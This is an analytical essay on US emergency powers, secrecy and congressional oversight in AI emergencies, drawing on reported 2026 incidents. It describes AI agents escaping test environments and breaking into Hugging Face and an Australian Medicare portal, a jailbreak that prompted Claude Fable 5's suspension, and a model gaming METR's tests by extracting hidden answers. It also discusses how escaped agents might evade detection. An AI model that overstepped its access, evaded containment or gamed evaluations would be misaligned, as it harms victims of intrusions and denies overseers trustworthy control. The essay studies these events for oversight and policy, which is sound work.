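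A president who cut off escaped AI agents without any statute would probably be relying on Congress having neither authorized nor forbidden it. The speed of the emergency would help him in court, especially if the shutdown lasted only a few days, but it would help him less if he kept the developer's model. Even in its 1986 opinion defending Reagan's failure to notify Congress about Iran, the Justice Department accepted that a president may need legislation to act on American soil.

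The second limit comes from *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), known as the *Keith* case after the trial judge. The government had wiretapped a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, and it argued that the president's power to protect national security allowed such surveillance without a warrant. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for domestic threats, without a dissenting vote, but did not decide what the president may do about foreign powers and their agents.

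Disconnecting a server is not obviously a search, so *Keith* may not bar the shutdown. Reading the developer's files or copying its weights probably is a search, and officials who did so without a warrant would have a much weaker legal case. They might claim that a foreign government controlled the escaped agents, which nobody could easily disprove on the first night.

### Powers a president could use instead

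Congress has passed several laws that a president might try to use against AI infrastructure. None of them was written for it.

| Power | What it allows | Can he use it secretly? | Who must be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking the use of property in which a foreign person or state has an interest | Partly. The emergency must be public | Congress, immediately and then every six months |
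| Defense Production Act | Making companies put government orders first, and allocating materials, services and facilities | Largely | The company, but not Congress for each order |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Closing or taking over wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | No. It requires a proclamation | The public |
| Invention secrecy order | Forbidding an applicant to disclose an invention described in a patent application | Yes | The applicant |
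| Draft presidential emergency action documents | Nothing by themselves | The drafts are secret | Nobody, until he uses a law that requires notice |

#### Foreign property and public emergencies

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. It would work well if a foreign company were running stolen weights on rented American servers, because the government could block the rental. It is a poor fit for the cut-off case, because the agents escaped from an American developer. Officials could look for a foreign connection, such as an overseas customer whose data was on the same machines, but that connection might not justify disconnecting everything else.

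The Act also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a model and its answers arguably qualify, but also that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

A president who uses this law must also follow the National Emergencies Act. The act requires him to send the declaration of emergency to Congress immediately and to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He must also specify which emergency powers he intends to use.

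The publication duty gives less warning than it seems to, because a president can issue new orders under an existing emergency. Presidents can renew an emergency every year, and dozens have been in force at once. One, declared in 2019, concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. If it covered the situation, a president could issue an order under it without announcing a new emergency. The Act also lets the president send significant orders to Congress under "means to assure confidentiality where appropriate", so some legislators would learn of a secret order while the public saw only the old declaration.

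#### Taking computing power without closing anything

The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without a declared emergency, although Congress must periodically renew most of it. The act works better for making companies supply something than for making them stop doing something. A president could require a cloud company to run the government's jobs before anyone else's, and the company could tell its other customers only that it was short of capacity.

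This makes the Act more useful in the pretext case than in the cut-off case. Officials could deprive a competitor of computing power without mentioning the competitor, as long as they could describe the government's own computing jobs as necessary for national defence. The Act also protects companies from claims for damages when they comply with an order, so the cloud company would have little reason to contest the order on its customer's behalf. Congress receives an annual report about the priority system, but the competitor could have missed a year of training runs by the time the report arrived.

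#### Wires, patents and drafts

Section 706 looks like an internet "kill switch" because it gives the president power over wire communications, which Congress added in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. A court might accept that this power covers the cables between data centres, but it is less clear that a building full of AI chips is a "facility or station for wire communication". The president would also have to proclaim a war or a threat of war. Software that escaped from an American company is neither, and the proclamation would alert the agents.

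Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the government can renew it. An order could stop a company from publishing a new training method, but it couldn't shut down a model or cover a method the company had never tried to patent.

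Presidential emergency action documents are orders and proclamations that officials draft in advance for a president to sign in a crisis. The practice began under Eisenhower, as part of planning for a nuclear attack. No law requires the president to show the drafts to Congress. A draft does not add to the president's legal power, but it can save hours. It may also contain a legal argument that nobody outside the executive branch has had a chance to question.

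None of these powers lets a president secretly disconnect American servers for any reason he likes. In an emergency, he might telephone the cloud companies and ask them to shut the agents down. Their contracts usually let them suspend customers whose software attacks other systems, and most companies would want the agents gone. If they agreed, he would not need an emergency statute for the shutdown, and no statute would require him to tell Congress.

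### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model used none of the powers in the table. On 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

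Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer because it could not block only foreign users on short notice, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. So a government order prompted the suspension, although it restricted only foreigners.

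#### A private letter with the force of law

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The government does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one stayed secret for only a few hours because Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg published the text four days later.

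The letter relied on two provisions of export law. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these grounds to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. It also cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that using software remotely is not an export.

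In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face. Export law covers "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might sometimes qualify. He thought a ban on all foreign access was harder to defend, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law did not cover it.

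An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Nobody could have brought that case if the letter had stayed secret.

#### Who in Congress knew

The letter was almost certainly not a covert action, so the covert action law did not require notice to the intelligence committees. Although the letter was aimed at foreign users, the department issued it as a regulatory order and left Anthropic free to name the government as the source.

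Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the following Tuesday that he had not yet been able to get a briefing on the reasoning. Senator Angus King, an independent, had not seen a full justification either, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. It is unclear from the article whether the administration had told the leaders of the intelligence committees.

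On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for the legal basis and the technical tests, and they asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These are sensible questions for a leader to ask on the first night of an AI emergency, but the members asked them six days after the models went down and gave Lutnick eight more days to answer.

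The order had not gone through much review inside the executive branch either, whereas a covert action finding needs at least the president's signature. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required. S&P Global (2026) reported that the departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

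#### What remains in dispute

The government acted over a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could be used to produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws found with it were minor and could also be found by other public models.

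Several legislators suspected another motive for the June letter. On 27 February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. The dispute is grounds for suspicion, but it does not prove why the department sent the letter.

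On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the reported technique, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The company restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

When a developer gets its model back after fixing a specific problem, the order looks more like a response to a real emergency than a pretext. But the model's quick return does not show that the danger justified the order, and Anthropic's public objections may have helped end the order sooner. A company that had agreed to stay silent would have had less leverage.

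#### A request to OpenAI

The other major intervention that summer was less formal. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit and that it had shared the customers' names with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. The administration lifted the restrictions in July after the Commerce Department tested the models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

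OpenAI described this preview as something it was asked to do, and no published order contradicts that, although *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". Still, OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. The next month, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government.

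This kind of request is harder to check than the letter to Anthropic because the official who makes it doesn't have to cite a statute, and a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court. Members of Congress could ask to see the Anthropic letter, but a telephone request might leave no written record.

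## When an AI emergency response needs secrecy

A president who asks a cloud company to keep an emergency request secret will probably say that the emergency requires it. He may be right, but secrecy could mean hiding the time of a shutdown from AI agents for two hours, or hiding the whole response from Congress and the developer for two years. Officials also have to act fast in an emergency, but speed doesn't by itself require secrecy.

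### Three questions and a test

Anyone who wants to keep an emergency action secret should have to say who must not know about it. That might be a foreign state, a criminal, the AI system itself, financial markets or the public. These audiences overlap, because AI agents with internet access can read whatever the public reads. But officials can brief a congressional leader on an order in a secure room without revealing it to those agents.

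Officials should also say whether they need to hide the threat, their method of dealing with it, the fact that they acted, their legal basis, or some combination of these. The method usually needs the most protection, and the legal basis usually needs the least because an escaped agent gains very little from knowing which statute the president relied on.

The last question is whether the secrecy should end at a fixed time, after an event such as a software repair, or never.

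Under the test these questions lead to, the government may keep a fact from an audience only while telling that audience would defeat the action. Disclosure defeats an action if it lets the target escape or lets someone else exploit the same weakness, but not if it only leads to a lawsuit or bad press.

This test is uncomfortably close to Charles Cooper's 1986 opinion, which let the president delay notice until he judged that it would not interfere with the operation. But Cooper's standard applied only to Congress and left the judgement to the president. Under this test, a good reason for withholding information from the public does not justify withholding it from the eight leaders, unless officials believe a leader would leak it. The test also needs a deadline that the people keeping the secret cannot extend, because they are badly placed to judge whether they still need secrecy.

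### Five situations

| Situation | Who must not know | What they must not know | When the secret should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights on a foreign server | The company running them | That officials have found the copy, and how they will disable it | When the server stops, unless officials are about to act against another copy |
| Sabotage of a foreign AI project | The foreign government | The method and timing | When the method no longer works or nobody plans to reuse it |
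| AI agents on outside servers | The agents, and therefore the public | The time and method of the cut-off | When the known copies are offline, usually within hours |
| An unpatched flaw found by a model | Anyone who might exploit it | The technical details | When a patch is available, or at a fixed deadline |
| A company refusing a lawful order | The company, briefly | When officials will arrive to enforce the order | When they arrive |

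If an American developer's model weights are stolen, officials should normally tell the developer at once, because it may be able to work out how the thief got in and stop a second theft. If officials suspect an employee, they can tell only the chief executive.

When agents escape, the cloud companies have to know because their engineers will carry out the response. The developer that lost control of the agents should know too, but officials should be careful how they tell it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a similar emergency, a warning sent through the developer's email might reach the agents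 first, so officials should telephone or send someone in person rather than leave the developer out.

A company that refuses a lawful order already knows about the order, so secrecy can at most stop the company from deleting or moving things before officials arrive. Publicity may matter little in this situation. In the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic announced the Commerce Department's letter within hours, and the letter still took effect. If an order concerns a dangerous way around a model's safeguards, the government can publish the order without describing the technique.

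Officials might also want to keep such an order secret because news of it could cause a market panic. That would justify delaying the announcement until the stock exchange closes, but not for a month, which would give everyone who knew the secret more time to trade on it.

### A secret with an end date

Software security already practices this kind of secrecy through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's developer privately and sets a deadline for a patch. The researcher publishes the details once the patch is out or the deadline has passed.

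Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If a patch arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, so the public learns that a problem exists before the technical details are released.

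The deadline works because the researcher controls it. A developer whose flaw is embarrassing or slow to fix would often prefer more time, much as a president would under Cooper's opinion.

OpenAI (2026) followed a similar practice when it disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It did not name the flawed product through which the models had reached the internet, because the product's developer was still working on a patch. This let OpenAI admit the attack without helping others repeat it. A week later, it named the product as Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages.

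AI may make the customary disclosure deadlines too long. Government cyber agencies have warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers, Cyber Daily reports. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, put the gap between detection and exploitation at about ten hours, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That is a politician's figure and probably doesn't describe every flaw, but if it is even roughly right, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days risks someone else finding it in that time.

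One alternative is to take the vulnerable system offline until the patch is ready. Australia did this in October 2026, closing several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers can infer from a closed website that something is wrong, but they can do little to exploit the flaw while the site is offline.

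### Sabotage between states

The best-known proposal for sabotaging foreign AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger them anyway, so rivals have good reason to stop it. Because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, they write, each state should expect its own bid for dominance to fail, which should deter it from trying.

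They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range in severity. A state might begin by spying on a project, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. The data-centre case falls somewhere in the middle of this range.

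The proposal requires secrecy only about the method of sabotage, because a rival that knew the method would repair the weakness. But the rival must know that sabotage is possible and roughly what would provoke it, because a threat cannot deter a government that has never heard of it. Quiet sabotage may even undermine deterrence. If a spoiled training run looks like bad engineering, the rival will fix what it thinks went wrong and try again.

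In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worried that attacks on AI projects could escalate. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens revenge for an attack, whereas under this scheme a state would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

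I think Arnold's objection is the harder one to answer, and secrecy strengthens it. The evidence about a foreign project will be classified, so very few people can find a mistake in it before the cooling fails. This is a reason to show the evidence to the intelligence committees, even if their members would need help with the technical parts.

The strongest reason for the government to hide its role afterwards is to avoid a war. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments sometimes keep quiet about each other's covert operations because publicity would push them to escalate. If the government wants to avoid retaliation for sabotage, admitting it publicly could provoke that retaliation even years later. Telling eight members of Congress in private doesn't put the same pressure on the foreign government to respond.

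### Hugging Face and Medicare

The test can be applied to two incidents that OpenAI's agents caused in 2026. In June, an agent obtained files from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and in July, agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither incident was a secret government action, but in both OpenAI had information that others needed and chose when to share it.

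| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public hears of the intrusion | 16 July | 24 September |
| The public hears of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

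Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had left behind. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them. This was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face's openness probably made it easier to connect the two investigations. A victim that publishes what it knows can reach people who have the missing information, even if it doesn't know who they are.

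Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the private warning to 20 July, nine days after the compromise began. For nearly all of that time OpenAI had not connected the compromise to its models, so the delay was not a decision to keep quiet.

But OpenAI could have known more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet, and that the tests continued after a security alert in June. A disclosure rule would not have helped much, because staff can't disclose an emergency they haven't recognised.

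After 21 July, OpenAI withheld most of the details. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted to know more about how the attack had happened and that OpenAI did not say when it would answer. The full technical report came out on 26 August. Some of this delay was reasonable, since OpenAI was still finding affected accounts and its outside reviewers were still working.

OpenAI's report also refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1". Naming the company would not defeat any action once its user's account was safe. The company may reasonably want privacy for its own reasons, but the test covers only the secrecy that a response needs.

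#### Medicare

In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody noticed for almost eight weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, which runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from documents the government released in parliament.

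OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details of the portal's flaw from the public. But only Services Australia could repair the portal, so keeping the flaw secret from the agency prevented the repair. OpenAI may have needed time to check its findings, since it was reviewing an enormous number of runs, but it could still have sent the agency a short, tentative warning on the first day.

OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Earlier that month, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If Altman knew about the breach by then, he could easily have told Marles but didn't.

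OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But he told reporters he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in warning the agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during the 83 days between the breach and the warning, so Australia was probably lucky that the known harm was small.

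The Australian government then kept the breach secret for two weeks. Withholding the details while technicians repaired the portal passes the test. The released messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Their worry was justified if they needed the time to make the portal safe, but not if they were only waiting for the prime minister's press statement to be finished.

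#### What Australia and California did next

On 10 November the Albanese government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The plans were based on a more tentative recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

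OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government has not settled the reporting deadline. It also needs to decide which models the duty covers, since The Next Web points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

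The government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. A list of unrepaired weaknesses should stay secret. But Marles told the public that the report showed Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good", a claim that nobody outside the government can check. Disclosing how long an email sat unread would not help an attacker, yet that information came out only after a senator asked for the documents.

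California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his investigators details of every incident. OpenAI had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

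OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organisations, published its findings and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If some of the unreported incidents involve unpatched flaws, the company has a reason to keep those details from the public for now. But telling state investigators in confidence seems unlikely to interfere with fixing the flaws.

### The case for longer secrecy

A capable AI system can use new public information against the people trying to contain it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found a recently published flaw in the software their test environment ran on and used it to gain more control. Agents that can do this could also read a news report about an impending shutdown. If the report explained how investigators had tracked the agents down, any surviving copy could avoid the mistakes that gave the others away.

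Disclosure may also remain dangerous after the agents are gone. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so a detailed public account of how investigators catch escaped agents could help a later model evade them. This might justify keeping some detection methods secret for years, longer than I would accept for almost anything else about a domestic emergency.

People could copy the attack as well. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to refine groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face and to use them deliberately. A precise account of what worked would save these attackers time. But defenders need some of the same information, and OpenAI evidently thought their need justified publishing a long technical report within six weeks.

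All of this supports keeping methods secret. Once the known agents are offline, it gives officials much less reason to hide that an emergency happened, who ordered the response, or which company lost its servers.

### The case against

Victims cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. Services Australia couldn't close a security hole for this reason, and an AI emergency could leave many organisations in the same position at once. In the Hugging Face incident alone, the agents used accounts on four other services. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He is likely to think this because his business is built on sharing models openly, but his company's experience in July supports his view.

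Long secrecy also helps a president who has invented the emergency. In the pretext case, officials can make all the same arguments for secrecy as in the cut-off case, and nobody outside the government can disprove them while the facts stay hidden.

Requiring the president to tell the developer's chief executive within a day, by telephone or in person, would distinguish the two cases better than most rules about Congress. In the cut-off case, the president should want to make that call because the developer knows how its agents behave and can help find the remaining copies. In the pretext case, he wants to avoid that call more than any other because the developer can check its own records and go to court.

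## Whether briefed legislators can judge technical claims

A congressional leader can receive prompt and honest notice of an AI emergency and still be unable to judge whether the order makes sense. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress set up the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, it described the leaders as having "special expertise and responsibility in intelligence matters". That expertise helps a leader guess how a foreign government will react to sabotage, but it is much less useful for deciding whether AI agents can keep running after losing half their servers.

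### What a leader has to judge

In the cut-off case, a leader would have to judge whether the threat is real, whether disconnecting the servers would stop it, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

| Judgement | What the leader could ask | Who could answer, apart from the officials |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | How do you know this is the escaped software and not an ordinary customer's? | The cloud companies and the developer, from their logs |
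| The order would stop it | Are there copies on servers that the order does not cover? | The developer in part, and possibly nobody in full |
| Nothing milder would | Why not block the agents' internet access and leave other customers running? | The cloud companies' engineers |

A leader who correctly judges the threat could still misjudge the remedy. If the agents have already copied themselves to servers in another country, disconnecting the American servers may achieve little and alert the remaining copies. The order might also work but be unnecessary, because the developer could have cancelled the agents' passwords in ten minutes.

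Officials will probably have more to show legislators about the threat than about anything else. In April 2026 House members watched demonstrations of how jailbroken AI models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Such a demonstration can be accurate without helping a legislator choose between two responses.

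### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

On 17 July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a letter to Vice President Cheney that day, he wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

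Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014) reproduce the letter in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* and describe what happened to it. They worked for Rockefeller, so they tell the story from his side. They cite the journalist James Risen's account that Rockefeller warned the White House he would be writing and that officials told him he had to write the letter himself, which would explain why it is handwritten. Cheney never answered, and the committee's leaders heard nothing more about the programme until the emergency briefing in March 2004.

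Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the New York Times had exposed the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, who had been at the same briefing, responded that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept complaining when Cheney ignored him. But a senator needs to know what to complain about, and Rockefeller had written in 2003, long before he had any public embarrassment to avoid, that he couldn't work this out without help.

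Bob Graham, who had led the committee before them, may not have realised there was anything to object to. According to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, he remembered a briefing on changes to international surveillance that "seemed fairly mechanical", but did not remember hearing that the programme covered people inside the United States. Officials may have left that out, or he may have missed it among the technical details.

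### The Iraq estimate

Senators had far more help in October 2002, when they voted on authorising war with Iraq. For ten days before the vote, they and their cleared aides could read a 92-page National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons.

Most senators apparently did not read the full National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq before voting on the war. In The Hill's survey, *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read it all before the vote, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall. The Washington Post had earlier cited sign-in logs in reporting that only six read it, but the intelligence committee later said no such record existed. The true number may be below 22, because by the time of the survey it was embarrassing to admit having voted without reading the estimate.

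Senator John Kerry said he read only the summary of the 92-page document because senior officials had briefed him personally and he "got it from them straight". Leaders in an AI emergency would also have to rely on officials, because nobody would have had time to write a document that long.

Senators who read the estimate still drew different conclusions from it. Senator Patrick Leahy found enough in it to vote against the war, while Roberts concluded that Iraq had the weapons. A Senate investigation later found that the agencies had overstated their evidence or made claims that the underlying intelligence did not support, according to NNBW's *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*. A senator who studied every page with a cleared aide could therefore still have been misled.

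The public version was worse because it left out the classified version's acknowledgement that there was "little specific information" on Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that the Senate committee criticised this kind of systematic alteration more sharply than mistakes made in haste. An aide who has to reduce a technical assessment to one page for a congressional leader will be tempted to cut similar statements of uncertainty.

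Having an expert at the briefing would have helped Rockefeller, who needed someone to explain what he was hearing. It would have helped less with Iraq, unless the expert could also see the reports behind the agencies' conclusions. In the cut-off case, the equivalent of those reports is the server logs.

### The technical help Congress has

Congress used to have its own agency for assessing technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office wrote studies for the committees and could draw on classified material. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter doubted that space weapons could ever provide the near-perfect missile shield President Reagan hoped for. The Pentagon objected, but the office refused to withdraw the paper. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year.

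The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Its staff could explain to a leader how AI agents spread, but their studies usually take months, and the intelligence agencies have generally not let the office review their core operations.

The Senate intelligence committee has also used a Technical Advisory Group of outside scientists and engineers since the late 1990s. Cleared experts who answer to Congress are close to what the eight leaders would need. But the group's job has been to advise one committee on long-running programmes, and only two of the eight leaders head that committee.

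The executive branch has its own small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, a congressional leader who asked the centre for a second opinion on a presidential order would be asking people who report to the president's staff.

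Congress has held some closed briefings on AI, mostly with AI companies. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. In late July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, 2026). On 14 September, Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026).

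AI companies are not neutral about their own models, but their briefings at least give Congress a source outside the executive branch. Legislators have had more trouble learning what the administration and the companies are doing together. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while members of Congress complained about an "ad-hoc" strategy. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two months later, two Democratic senators were still asking how far the industry had influenced an AI framework that the administration had not released.

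The government can check some claims without the companies' help. In 2026, government watchdogs asked the four most-used AI platforms to plan a terrorist attack in the United States, and all four produced a proposal, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Anyone with an account could run that sort of test. The government could not check claims about an escaped agent running an unreleased model this way, because only the developer has the model to test.

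### One model, three honest numbers

Even a technical claim from a careful and independent source can mislead a leader who hears only the number. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

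The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one software task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests were checking. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
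|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

Depending on whether an official wanted to frighten or reassure the eight leaders, the official could truthfully tell them that outside experts had measured the model at over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, or at 11 hours, about a day and a half of work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

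The test wasn't designed to measure how well a model evades capture, so the frightening number, "over 270 hours", would be a poor estimate of that too, though there's a decent argument for using it. The usual method counts cheating as failure because the aim is to measure how well a model does the task it was given. But in the cut-off case, the leader wants to know what agents can do when they ignore the rules, and that includes breaking out of a test.

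A leader with no technical background could ask the official how the testers treated cheating only if somebody had mentioned that cheating was an issue. It would be easier to ask what the people who produced the number think is wrong with it. That question would have worked for METR's result and for the Iraq estimate's figures on chemical weapons.

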